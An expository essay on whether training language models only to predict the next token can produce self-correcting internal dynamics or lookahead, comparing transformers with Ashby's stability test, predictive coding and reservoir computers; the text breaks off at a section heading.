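# Self-stabilising organisation and lookahead in systems trained only to predict the next token

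## Next-token training and the meaning of self-stabilising

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next piece, or token. Developers build one by next-token training, in which they adjust the model until it gives higher probability to each token that actually comes next in a very large body of existing text. Chatbots, coding agents and most other AI systems that write text start from a model of this kind.

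People disagree about whether training a model only to predict the next token can give it an internal organisation that corrects itself after a disturbance, or that works out later text in advance. Some think nothing in learning to predict other people's text pushes a model towards either. Others think that predicting well enough requires mechanisms of this kind. Much of the disagreement is about what "corrects itself" means, which is hard to define without some idea of how the models work.

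### How the model computes a prediction

The pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026), a set of lecture notes for mathematicians, splits "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens, three of which make up "echidna". A model's vocabulary typically contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026).

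One way to predict the next word is to count which words followed the same phrase in a large library. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, did a version of this with pairs of words in 1948. The method fails quickly as phrases get longer, because most long phrases have never occurred before. When Williamson wrote his notes, Google found no page containing even "tickled an echidna". A useful predictor therefore has to generalise from phrases in its training data to new ones, and nearly all current language models do this with a transformer, a type of neural network.

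The transformer first turns each token into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It then sends these lists through a stack of layers, anywhere from a dozen to more than a hundred. The list at a given token position and layer is a hidden state. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions: the network computes a "query" at one position, compares it with a "key" at each position it may draw on, and brings back a weighted mix of information, mostly from the positions whose keys match best. The second, a feed-forward network, processes each position by itself. Neither part overwrites the hidden state. Both add to it, so that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) can write the hidden state after layer $\ell$ as a running sum:

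$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

After the last layer, a final step converts the hidden state at each position into probabilities for the next token.

Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the fifth token depends only on tokens one to five. This restriction lets the model predict the next token at every position of a text in parallel, without any prediction depending on the token being predicted.

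Training then needs a score. For a text $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ the score, or loss, is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1 \ldots x_{t-1})$$

The loss is the sum, over every position in the text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token. A probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, and a probability of 1 adds nothing. After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent shifts all the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

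### Teacher forcing and free-running generation

Suppose a model is trained on the sentence "The kettle began to whistle", with each word counted as one token. At the second position, it predicts the next word from "The kettle". If it gives 30% to "was" and 2% to "began", this position adds about 3.9 to the loss, because the text has "began". The next prediction then starts from "The kettle began", so the model never has to continue a sentence that opens "The kettle was", even though it gave "was" the higher probability.

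This is teacher forcing, in which the model always receives the correct earlier tokens and never its own guesses. "Correct" only means that the tokens match the text, so a misprint in the text counts as correct.

When the model is in use, there is no existing text to supply the next token, so the software draws one from the model's probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again. If it draws "was", the input becomes "The kettle was", and the model has to continue from there. This is called free-running generation, or autoregressive generation in the technical literature.

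Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, complain that critics keep conflating teacher-forced training with free-running generation. The familiar worry that small errors compound over a long output concerns generation, and it assumes that training has produced an accurate predictor. Whether teacher forcing produces one is a separate question.

Doubts about self-correction start with the gap between training and generation. The next-token loss scores one prediction at a time, and *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) points out that it does not score what happens when a model continues from its own output. A blog essay, *LLMs are trained to assume their output is perfect*, compares a model in training to a worker who adds single words to mathematical proofs. Each proof is flawless up to that point, whatever the worker guessed last time.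 Later, the worker has to write whole proofs alone. The essay offers this as a speculative explanation for why models too readily treat their own output as correct.

Teacher forcing gives a model no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, which is a decent reason to expect no self-correction. But it does give the model practice in predicting how other people recover from theirs, since plenty of existing text contains a wrong step followed by a correction. How far this can substitute for practice on the model's own mistakes is an empirical question.

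### Base models and post-trained models

A base model is a model trained only to predict the next token. Williamson describes it as something like a lossy compression of the internet, about as likely as the internet to insult, lie or lapse into gibberish. Developers turn it into an assistant or agent by post-training, which usually includes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers and still uses teacher forcing. Reinforcement learning doesn't use teacher forcing. The model generates text itself, and training makes the text that scores well more likely. After reinforcement learning, a model has learned from text it generated, so if it corrects itself, we can't credit next-token training alone.

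Researchers can separate the two influences when developers publish both the base and post-trained versions of a model. The Olmo 3 family of open models is the most convenient example. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model: the base model and twelve versions post-trained from it by different routes, including six that went straight to reinforcement learning. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models from four developers with their post-trained versions, and includes snapshots after each stage of post-training for three of the six. Researchers can use such material to find the stage at which a property first appears.

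However, "base model" has become a less clear category. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, describes three stages of base training, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens in the first and far fewer in the other two. The later stages concentrate on mathematics, code, reasoning and instruction following to prepare the model for post-training. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes including long step-by-step reasoning traces in every phase of base training and making them the majority of the mix in the middle phases. Such traces usually come from other models trained with reinforcement learning, and they contain a lot of backtracking. A base model trained on them has still only learned to predict next tokens, but some of those tokens record another system correcting its own mistakes. A positive result in a base model from before this practice spread is therefore stronger evidence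 about next-token training than the same result in a recent one.

### A test for self-stabilising

Cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, has a simple test for stability. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, puts it this way: push the system out of a state in which it would otherwise stay, leave it to its own laws, and watch whether it comes back. In symbols, let $a$ be the resting state, $D$ the push, and $T$ the rule that takes the system from each state to the next. The state $a$ is stable under $D$ if and only if

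$$\lim_{n \to \infty} T^n D(a) = a$$

Ashby's examples are a cube, a cone and a billiard ball. A cube tilted by five degrees drops back onto its face. A cone balanced on its point falls over when tilted. A billiard ball pushed along a table stays where the push left it, neither rolling back nor rolling further. Ashby calls this neutral equilibrium, which is easy to mistake for stability because nothing dramatic happens.

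He also points out that a claim that a system is stable is incomplete unless it specifies which disturbances the system can withstand. For example, a pencil standing on its flat end may return upright after a one-degree tilt but fall over after a five-degree tilt.

A thermostat with its heater passes the test. If an open window cools the room, the drop in temperature trips a switch that turns on the heater, and the room warms up again. A recorded message fails because, if someone skips it forward ten seconds, it stays ten seconds ahead until it ends. Like a billiard ball, it does not correct the disturbance. The message does seem to recover if someone briefly covers the loudspeaker, but covering it does not affect anything that determines what plays next.

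A fair test therefore has to disturb something that later behaviour depends on, and the system's own dynamics have to bring it back. Teacher forcing doesn't meet the second condition. The model that favoured "was" is back on "The kettle began" one position later because the text supplies "began" whatever the model predicted.

Text also keeps changing as it is generated, so there is no single resting state to return to, but stability does not always require one. One definition in the Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics, allows a return to a repeating motion as well as to rest. For a language model, the natural comparison is between a disturbed run and the same run left alone, to see whether they become alike again. Where software draws tokens at random, even two undisturbed runs will differ, so the probabilities should be compared instead. Ashby gives the same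 advice about roulette, where nobody can predict the next colour but the chance of red stays the same.

### Three time scales

For a language model, "later" can mean at least three things, and the test comes out differently for each.

Within one pass through the layers, an experimenter can alter a hidden state at layer 10 of 40, say, and let the other 30 layers run. Because the hidden state is a running sum, the change persists by default. If the later layers add what they would have added anyway, it reaches the last layer intact, like the displaced billiard ball. The hidden state returns to what it would have been only if later layers write something that cancels the change. Ashby's single rule $T$, repeated without end, only approximates this process, because there are just 30 steps and each layer has its own parameters. In practice, the test is whether the gap between the altered and unaltered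 states has narrowed by the last layer.

Across generated tokens, the rule does repeat, since the same model runs once for every new token. The state is the text so far. The experimenter swaps a word or inserts a stray sentence, then lets the model continue generating from its own output. The altered words stay in the input, so the whole state can't return to what it was, but the later text can return to its earlier subject, argument or style.

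Stabilisation could occur across successive rounds of training. People post a model's output online, developers collect it with other online text, and the next model trains on it. If one model overuses a phrase, the next round might reduce or amplify the overuse. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, an essay that compares language models with theories of the brain, argues that this process gives rise to a control loop between a language model's internal picture of the world and the world outside. Any resulting stability would be a property of the developers, the public and the models together, so it would reveal little about the inside of any one model.

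A model that is self-stabilising on one time scale may not be on others. It might smooth out changes between its layers and still go permanently off course after a single irrelevant sentence.

### Lookahead, and where it meets stability

Lookahead is internal computation about tokens later than the next one. Lookahead and stability can each exist without the other. A thermostat is stable but computes nothing about the future. A delivery robot that plans its whole route in advance and then replays the turns without checking its position has lookahead, but it isn't stable, because if it is moved one street over, it will stay one street off for the rest of the route.

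The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) reports that small models trained to read hidden states could recover tokens two or three places ahead from the middle layers of GPT-J-6B, a base language model. This is some evidence of lookahead, but it has no bearing on stability because the experimenters read the hidden states without disturbing them.

The loss formula allows lookahead, even though each of its terms concerns a single token. Later positions draw on earlier hidden states through attention, so during training a bad prediction at position nine can change how the model computes its hidden state at position three. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) identifies this as one way in which models come to hold information they don't need for predicting the very next token.

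A satnav combines lookahead with self-stabilisation, because it stores a destination and computes a new route after a missed turn. Suppose that a model at "The kettle" already represents "whistle" as a word it will produce later, and an experimenter forces the next word to be "was". If the model continues with "starting to whistle", it has kept its target and changed the route. If the experimenter erases the target from the hidden states, and the model restores it or chooses "coming to the boil" instead and shapes the intervening words to fit, that is also a corrective loop. A simpler explanation has to be excluded first, which is that a model with no target might also produce "whistle" because the word is likely at that point. Experimenters can't distinguish these explanations from the output alone, so they have to change the hidden states and observe what the model does next.

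### Two claims to test

The question about next-token training contains two claims, which need different evidence.

The first is that next-token training rules out such organisation. This claim covers every model such training could produce, so one clear counterexample in a base model would refute it, while repeatedly failing to find one would only make it more plausible. Its defenders usually contrast next-token training with predictive coding, a theory in which the brain compares its predictions with its input and uses the error to correct its internal state.

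One very strong version of the claim is mathematically false. Bachmann and Nagarajan restate the chain rule of probability, which implies that for any distribution over texts, some next-token predictor can reproduce it. This includes texts whose writers make mistakes and recover. But training may not find such a predictor, and its hidden states may not pass a disturbance test.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives a different argument against the first claim. He argues that a training objective doesn't describe the machinery it produces, just as evolution selected people for reproduction, yet someone doing algebra isn't thinking about reproduction. His example is Claude, a post-trained model from Anthropic, which predicts line breaks by tracking its place in the line along a helix in a six-dimensional space, a mechanism nobody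 would have guessed from the loss formula. The argument removes a bad reason for believing the first claim, namely that the loss refers only to the next token, but it gives no example of a self-stabilising model.

The second claim is that existing models have self-stabilising organisation. Only measurement can support it, for one model and one time scale at a time, under specified disturbances. For this claim, evidence from post-trained models counts as much as evidence from base models. A chatbot that recovers from a damaged hidden state would be good evidence for the second claim, but would not affect the first unless its base model also recovers.

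## What predictive-coding systems have that language models lack

Predictive coding is both a theory of the brain and a family of computer models. In these models, a network uses its prediction errors to correct its internal state for as long as it runs. Language models also learn from prediction errors, but only during training, when the errors are used to adjust their parameters. Whether this difference matters for self-stabilisation depends on what the correction does.

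### How an error corrects the state

Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published the standard model in 1999 as an account of the visual cortex. Jiang and Rao (2021), in *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function*, derive its equations from the aim of making prediction errors small. Let $x$ be the input, such as the brightness values in a patch of an image, and let $r$ be the network's state, which is its current estimate of what produced the input. A matrix of weights $W$ turns the estimate into a prediction. Leaving out some refinements, each step is

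$$e = x - Wr, \qquad r \leftarrow r + k\,W^{\top} e$$

The error $e$ is the input minus the prediction. The transpose $W^{\top}$ converts this error into a change in the estimate, and $k$ scales the change.

The smallest possible example uses a single number for each quantity, with $x = 1$, $W = 1$, $k = 0.5$, and an estimate that starts at 0.

| Step | Estimate $r$ | Error $e$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
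| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

The error halves at each step, and the estimate approaches 1. If an experimenter pushes the settled estimate to 3, the error becomes −2, and the estimate moves to 2, then 1.5, then 1.25. It returns under the network's own rule, so the network passes Ashby's test. But feeding errors back gives stability only if the steps are small enough. Each step multiplies the error by $1 - kW^2$, so with $k = 2.5$ the factor is −1.5 and the estimate swings further from 1 each time.

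The full model stacks several such networks, and each level predicts the state of the level below. The error from below and the prediction from above both pull on a state in the middle, and the less noisy one has more weight. The network therefore settles at a compromise, with some error remaining. If the input suggests 1, the level above predicts 0 and both are equally reliable, the state settles at 0.5. If the noise in the input has four times the variance of the noise in the prediction, it settles at 0.2.

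The same errors also change $W$, much more slowly. For a still image, the state settles first and the weights then shift a little. So there are two loops, a fast one that corrects the estimate and a slow one that corrects the model behind it. Next-token training clearly has a counterpart to the slow loop, but whether language models have a counterpart to the fast one is disputed.

Jiang and Rao point out that when the estimate starts at zero, the first step of predictive coding does the same thing as an ordinary feedforward network. It multiplies the input by the weights and passes the result up. The feedforward network stops there, at 0.5 in the table. *ActPC-Geom* (2025), a proposal for building AI systems on predictive coding, draws a similar contrast with transformers. It connects predictive coding with Hopfield networks, where stored patterns are attractors, so part of a pattern is enough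 to pull the network into the whole. It argues that one forward pass of a transformer doesn't easily bring back what the parameters have memorised unless the relevant tokens are in the context.

One pass through a transformer involves many steps, because each layer adds to the hidden state. A predictive-coding estimate is also a running sum, but its designer has fixed what gets added, which is always a correction computed from an error. In a transformer, training determines what each layer adds. A 40-layer model has room for dozens of successive corrections, but its design neither requires nor prevents using the layers that way.

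### Input that changes, and input that stops

For moving scenes, the model predicts first and corrects afterwards. A second matrix $V$ carries the estimate forward in time, and a gain $G$ sets how much the new error counts:

$$\bar r_t = V r_{t-1}, \qquad r_t = \bar r_t + G\,W^{\top}(x_t - W \bar r_t)$$

Engineers use a version of this, the Kalman filter, for tracking. Suppose a network is tracking a hare that runs two metres per step. The network estimates the hare's position as 10 metres, so it predicts 12 for the next step. The observed position is 13, and a gain of 0.5 corrects half the error, making the new estimate 12.5. If a glitch then puts the estimate 8 metres out, the next three observations reduce the gap to 4, 2 and 1 metres.

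With the gain set to zero, the network runs on its own predictions without using its input, which Jiang and Rao describe as a way to simulate the future for planning. An 8-metre error in the hare's position then persists, like the displacement of Ashby's billiard ball. The network had been recovering because its input kept supplying the hare's actual position.

A language model in free-running generation receives no outside text, so it resembles a predictive-coding network with the gain on sensory prediction errors set to zero. Comparing it with a predictive-coding network that still receives sensory input is therefore unfair. A stack of predictive-coding networks does keep one advantage when the input stops, because the higher levels continue to pull the lower ones towards their predictions. If a higher level still represents a hare heading for a particular hedge, it can correct an error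 in the lower level's estimate of the hare's position, although nothing corrects the higher level itself.

Jiang and Rao also describe a version that discards any error above a threshold. It can recognise a toy duck behind another object because it ignores the pixels that don't fit the duck. But it can't recover from large pushes. If the one-number network discarded errors larger than 1, the estimate that the experimenter pushed to 3 would stay at 3.

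Active inference adds action to predictive coding. A system can reduce a prediction error by changing its estimate to fit the input, or by changing the world so that the input fits the estimate. In Jiang and Rao's navigation example, the system predicts that it will pass certain landmarks and reach a goal, and picks the movements that make those predictions come true. A thermostat works on roughly this principle, with a "prediction" of 20 degrees that it never revises.

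### The argument from missing feedback

The case against language models can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. A predictive-coding system feeds its errors back into its state while it runs, and this lets it recover from disturbances.
2. A transformer uses its errors only in training, to change its parameters.
3. Teacher forcing keeps the model's own mistakes out of its input during training.
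4. So next-token training builds no corrective loop.

Few people defend the argument in exactly this form. The published versions are narrower, and they disagree about which loop is missing.

In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr, Karl Friston (who developed active inference) and colleagues argue that language models lack a feedback loop between action and perception. Organisms have to control how their actions affect what they sense, so they constantly test their models of the world, whereas language models learn passively from text. Pezzulo and colleagues conclude that such systems lack the basis for genuine understanding. Even if they are right, this implies little about stability, because the one-number network never acts on anything and still returns to its estimate.

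Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, reply that passivity is a matter of degree. They count a model's outputs as its actions. People carry out plans the model writes, other software uses its text, and its outputs end up in later models' training data. On this view, language models already fit active inference, except that the loop from action back to perception is too slow. When they wrote, developers trained a new generation of models about once a year. They expected developers to speed up the loop by training on user conversations or updating models continuously, and they expected this to make models more agent-like.

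Kulveit and colleagues liken a language model's training to perception. In Rao and Ballard's model, however, perception is the settling of $r$, while changing $W$ is learning. Training therefore corresponds to the slow loop, even though they compare it to perception, and the fast loop has no clear counterpart. The closest they come is to list in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples in its input without any change to its parameters, as a minimal way for a model to register the results of its actions. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, the essay that preceded the paper, acknowledges the gap more openly, noting that the brain theory assumes continuous learning and draws no line between training and use.

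In *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025) treat next-token training as a form of predictive coding. They have a decent case for the slow loop, because under specific assumptions the weight changes in predictive coding converge to those of backpropagation, which developers use to compute gradients for language models. They find that language models lack action, hierarchical composition and episodic memory.

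They criticise transformers for having no separate part that chooses actions and sends a copy of each command to the part that predicts. Brains send such copies, called efference copies, so that sensory areas can prepare for a movement's effects. They accept that developers of AI agents treat some tokens as actions and that reinforcement learning trains models to choose them well, but object that one network then handles both inputs and actions and mixes them up. They propose keeping the world model separate from the networks that choose actions, though each part of the world model could still be a transformer.

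The other two items are more directly relevant to stability. A higher level that changes slowly can correct a lower one, as in the example of the hare and the hedge, and a stored episode could restore a state that the network has lost. The context window gives transformers a partial substitute for episodic memory by keeping earlier tokens available verbatim. The list omits the fast loop, even though Rao and colleagues explain that prediction errors in the brain update both the estimate and the weights.

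### From the training method to the trained model

The weakest step in the argument is the last one, which infers what a model contains from how it learns. Scott Alexander's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* adds a comparison with the brain to its point about evolution. Alexander argues that the brain also organises itself by predicting the next piece of sensory data, yet a person doing a sum is carrying the one, not forecasting sensations. If training on prediction ruled out richer machinery in language models, it would also rule it out in people.

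This reply only partly answers the argument from missing feedback. Alexander describes predictive coding purely as a way of updating synaptic weights, which is the slow loop, so someone could accept the whole description and still hold that brains have a fast loop that language models lack. The reply does show that the absence of a fast loop in the training process doesn't imply its absence in the trained model. Natural selection, for example, gives animals no running signal about their body temperature, yet it produced animals that regulate their temperature by shivering and sweating.

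However, those animals' ancestors had lived through cold nights, and a corrective mechanism spreads only where there is something for it to correct. Under teacher forcing, the model trains on text written by other people, so it learns to cope with their mistakes and not its own. For example, a model that treated a misspelt name as a new character would predict the rest of the story badly, so gradient descent would push it to recognise the name. This may not help the model recover from its own mistakes, which may be quite different from a typist's.

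The essay *LLMs are trained to assume their output is perfect* calculates that a model giving 99% probability to each correct character in a 142-character addition has a $0.99^{142}$, or about 24%, chance of writing the whole thing without an error. Using this figure as the success rate assumes that the model never repairs an error, so it can't be evidence for that assumption. The essay's real-life example is Claude playing Pokémon, writing a wrong note and then getting stuck because it trusts the note. But Claude has had reinforcement learning, which should avoid this problem according to the essay, so the example is weak evidence that teacher forcing is to blame.

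### Errors that a model can compute while reading

A transformer uses its loss only in training. When the model is in use, nobody computes the loss, and no connection carries it back into the hidden states. But the model's input contains the information needed to compute an error. At "kettle", the model predicts the next word, and one position later it receives the actual word, "began". Attention at "began" can fetch what the model computed at "kettle", including an early version of that prediction, and a feed-forward layer can compare the prediction with the actual word. The model therefore has everything the fast loop needs, but one token late.

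In-context learning is the natural place to look for such a mechanism. Suppose a text gives the pairs 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and then asks for the partner of 3. One way to answer is to assume a rule $y = wa$, start with $w = 0$, and improve $w$ by gradient descent on the examples:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta \sum_i (y_i - w a_i)\,a_i$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, $w$ goes from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and the answer for 3 goes from 0 to 3, 4.5 and 5.25. The correct answer is 6, so the gap halves at each step, just as in the predictive-coding table. Each step changes the answer for a new input $a_q$ by

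$$\eta \sum_i (y_i - w a_i)\,(a_i a_q)$$

This has the form of a simplified attention layer. The product $a_i a_q$ measures how well a key matches the query, and the layer retrieves the error on each example. A layer with fixed parameters can therefore do one step of error correction, and a stack of them can do several.

Johannes von Oswald and colleagues reported in 2023 that small transformers trained on regression problems learn to do something close to error correction within a single forward pass. These transformers were not language models. Their entire task was to fit a rule to examples, so training rewarded exactly this procedure, which ordinary text seldom does so cleanly. The result shows that the architecture allows error correction within a pass, but not whether next-token training on text produces it.

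For models trained on text, the best evidence comes from structural priming, the tendency of speakers to repeat a grammatical construction they have just heard. English speakers can say "gave her a book" or "gave a book to her", and they tend to use whichever form they heard last. The tendency is stronger when the construction was surprising for its verb, which psychologists call the inverse frequency effect. An error-driven learner would behave this way. If a verb takes the "to" construction 90% of the time, a sentence with "to" produces an error of 0.1 and a sentence without it an error of 0.9, so the second sentence should shift expectations nine times as far.

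Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, used the inverse frequency effect to test whether in-context learning is error-driven. Off-the-shelf language models showed the effect, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that in-context learning can count as a form of error-driven learning. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) also found an inverse frequency effect, which depended on the verb. This behaviour doesn't establish the mechanism, though, because a Bayesian reader would also change its expectations more after a more surprising sentence, without ever subtracting a prediction from an input.

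The same group later studied hidden states in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026). They report results for Llama-2-13B, a 40-layer base model, and saw no qualitative difference in two smaller Llama models. They gave the model several sentences with the same verb and construction and recorded its hidden state at the verb of the last one. They then steered the model by averaging ten such recordings and adding the result to the hidden state at the verb of a new sentence with no context. From layer 15 onwards, this moved the model towards the construction in the original sentences, as priming does, but it did not reproduce the inverse frequency effect. Recordings from verbs that already favoured "to" pushed the model further towards "to", the opposite of what error correction predicts.

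Zhou and colleagues then defined an error for each verb and construction, found a direction in the recorded vectors that tracked it, and changed the vectors along that direction. The model's preferences shifted by graded amounts, in the pattern expected from error-driven updating. The hidden states therefore hold something like an error that affects the model's preferences, but copying the vector into a new sentence doesn't reproduce the updating. The researchers suggest that the missing part may work more like a temporary change to the feed-forward layers than like an added vector. They also caution that their error measure partly reflects which construction the earlier sentences used.

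My reading of this evidence would be too generous if it ignored the direction of the correction.

If in-context learning is error correction, it corrects the model's expectations to fit the text. A stray sentence in the text would then shift those expectations towards itself, and a stranger sentence would shift them further. A predictive-coding network responds to corrupt input in the same way, unless it has a threshold for discarding large errors. Both systems would recover better from a disturbance to their internal state than from one to their input.

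### Where a transformer's corrections can go

The argument is partly right, in that a plain transformer's architecture has no built-in error for how far its state lands from where it was heading. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026), which compares transformers with its own predictive-coding model, describes each of a transformer's forward passes as "essentially a fresh computation, not a running extrapolation". The predictive-coding model has this error as well as one for the word that arrives.

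The computation is not entirely "fresh", because attention uses hidden states from earlier positions, which software usually stores to save time. But these states depend only on the text so far, so recomputing them would give the same numbers. The real restriction is that information can only move up through the layers. At layer 10, a position can attend only to what earlier positions held on entering layer 10. What the model computes at layer 30 can therefore influence higher layers at later positions, but it cannot influence layer 10.

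A correction can therefore only pass from lower layers to higher ones. A 40-layer transformer can make at most a few dozen successive corrections to one estimate, however long the text is. The network tracking the hare makes one per observation, for as long as the observations continue. Recurrent networks, which carry a state from each token to the next, don't have this limit either, and *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* describes them as a more primitive version of its own design.

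### When the model reads its own output

During free-running generation, a language model's output does return to the running system. The last layer's output determines a token, which then enters at the first layer, creating a path from the top of the network back to the bottom. The path is narrow because only the chosen token gets through, but this can repeat for as long as the model writes.

The output that returns to the model as input is a poor error signal, however. Suppose the model gives "was" a probability of 0.3. If the software draws "was", the error for that word is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If it draws something else, the error is −0.3. The first happens 30% of the time and the second 70%, so the average error is $0.3 \times 0.7 - 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0$. If a human writer supplies the next word and uses "was" 60% of the time, the average error is 0.3, the amount by which the model's probability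 is too low. On average, then, a model's errors on another person's text show how its predictions are wrong, but its errors on its own output don't. If the software sharpens the probabilities before drawing, as many systems do, the average error points towards the words that already had the highest probabilities.

Predictive coding avoids this confusion by keeping the prediction $Wr$ separate from the input $x$. Kulveit and colleagues observe that a language model's outputs become part of its input, with nothing to mark them as its own. They compare this to delusions of control, in which people can't tell their own actions from outside influences, and suggest that developers make the model's outputs distinguishable from the rest of its input. The efference copies that Rao and colleagues want would serve the same purpose.

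Even if the average is zero, a model might use individual errors. When the software draws a word with a probability of 2%, that word stays in the text, and a model that has learned how writers recover from odd words may return to more probable text. That would be stability in Ashby's sense, but the more probable text may not be true. Recovering the truth takes outside information, such as the error message a coding agent reads after running a program, which puts the gain back above zero. Such agents have usually had post-training, so their recoveries don't show what next-token training can do alone.

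## Recurrent networks trained to predict the next step

Because a recurrent network applies the same rule at every step, researchers can calculate whether a disturbance grows or shrinks. Many of these networks learn by teacher forcing on a series of measurements and then run on their own output, much as language models do with text. These are the cases where researchers can quantify how next-step training affects stability.

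### A signal that never changes

Take a signal that always equals 1, and a predictor that receives the current value $u$ and predicts the next one as

$$f(u) = 1 + k(u - 1)$$

Under teacher forcing, $u$ is always 1, so the prediction is always 1 and the loss is zero for every $k$. Gradient descent therefore leaves $k$ at its initial value. If the predictor instead runs on its own output, starting from 1.1, each step multiplies the error by $k$.

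| Steps | Error if $k = 0.5$ | Error if $k = 1$ | Error if $k = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.1 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 5.8 |

These cases correspond to Ashby's cube, billiard ball and cone, and all three get a perfect training score. The data don't determine $k$, so teacher forcing neither produces stability here nor prevents it.

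Different data would teach the predictor to correct deviations. Suppose an engineer adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to each input but keeps the target at 1. The prediction is then wrong by $k\varepsilon$, and the average squared error is $k^2$ times the variance of the noise. This error is smallest at $k = 0$, so the predictor learns to return straight to 1 after any deviation.

The signal might also deviate and recover by itself. Say that random knocks push it away from 1, and that each deviation then shrinks by a factor $a$ per step:

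$$u_{t+1} - 1 = a(u_t - 1) + \text{knock}$$

The average loss is now $(k - a)^2$ times the variance of the signal, plus a constant, so training sets $k = a$. If deviations in the data halve at each step, the predictor learns $k = 0.5$, and its own errors also halve at each step when it runs on its own output. It learns this rate of decay from the training signal, which contains none of its own errors.

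This only works for deviations that occur in the data. If a signal has two components and only one of them ever deviates, training determines how quickly that component returns but does not constrain the other's rate.

### Closing the loop on a chaotic system

Reservoir computing applies the same procedure to much harder signals. Engineers connect hundreds or thousands of nodes at random, feed in a signal, and never adjust the connections. They fit only the output weights, usually by least squares, so that the network's state gives the next value of the signal. Leaving out refinements, each step is

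$$r_{t+1} = \tanh(A r_t + W_{\text{in}} u_t + b), \qquad \hat u_{t+1} = W_{\text{out}}\, r_{t+1}$$

During training $u_t$ is the real signal. Afterwards the engineers replace it with the prediction $\hat u_t$, which closes the loop.

*Attractor Reconstruction by Machine Learning* (Lu, Hunt and Ott, 2018) gives four conditions under which the closed loop reproduces the attractor of the system that generated the signal. First, while the network receives the real signal, it must synchronise with the source, so that its state reflects the source's current state and no longer depends on its own starting state. Second, the network's state must retain enough information to recover the signal. Third, the fitted output weights must recover the signal accurately. A network that meets these three conditions forecasts well in the short term. Fourth, to reproduce the attractor in the long term, the states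 that the network visited under teacher forcing must also attract nearby states once the loop is closed.

Synchronisation is a kind of stability, since two copies of the network that start in different states converge if they receive the same input. But the input corrects the difference, as it did for the network tracking the hare. The fourth condition concerns a network with no outside input, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee it. Least squares fits the output weights on the states that the network visited. Whether the closed loop brings neighbouring states back to that set depends on how the weights act just outside it, as it depended on $k$ for the constant signal.

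The test has to allow for chaos, in which tiny differences grow quickly even though the system stays within a bounded region, so even a perfect copy of a chaotic source would drift away from it step by step. Lu and colleagues therefore separate error growth along the attractor from error growth away from it, and measure both with Lyapunov exponents, the average exponential rates at which tiny errors grow. For the constant signal, the exponent is $\ln k$ per step, or −0.69 for $k = 0.5$ and +0.41 for $k = 1.5$. The learned attractor is stable if every exponent for directions leading off it is negative. A stable copy keeps the source's long-run statistics, which Lu and colleagues call its climate, even after its trajectory has diverged from the source's.

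Lu and colleagues tested this on the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system with three variables, using a network of 2,000 nodes. They compared two versions that differed only in the strength of the input connections, 0.012 and 0.014. Both forecast the real trajectory for about ten time units. After that, the 0.014 version kept behaving like the Lorenz system over the long term, while the 0.012 version settled into a repeating cycle that isn't part of the Lorenz attractor. The largest exponent for leaving the attractor crosses zero at a strength of about 0.013. Across all the strengths they tried, the networks left the attractor at exactly the values where the calculated exponent was positive.

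This refutes the general form of the argument from missing feedback. The 0.014 network learned by teacher forcing alone, with a small penalty on large output weights, and it stays on a complicated pattern while running on its own output. The random connections don't fully explain this stability, because the output weights are part of the closed loop and the exponent depends on them. However, a reservoir computer is not a language model, and its random connections were chosen so that the effects of old disturbances would fade.

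The 0.012 network is also self-stabilising, because its repeating cycle is an attractor, but its training data never contained that cycle. Hart (2024), in *Attractor reconstruction with reservoir computers*, describes this as a common way to fail. Even when the one-step error is very small, the closed loop may end up at a fixed point or in a cycle it was not trained on.

Hart also shows that a network can copy an attractor's shape without copying how fast the source returns to it. To get the rates right, the influence of the network's past states under teacher forcing has to fade considerably faster than the source returns to its attractor. If it fades more slowly, the network returns at its own slow rate instead of the source's. Its output may still look right, because the difference is in how it recovers from a push.

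### Noise in training

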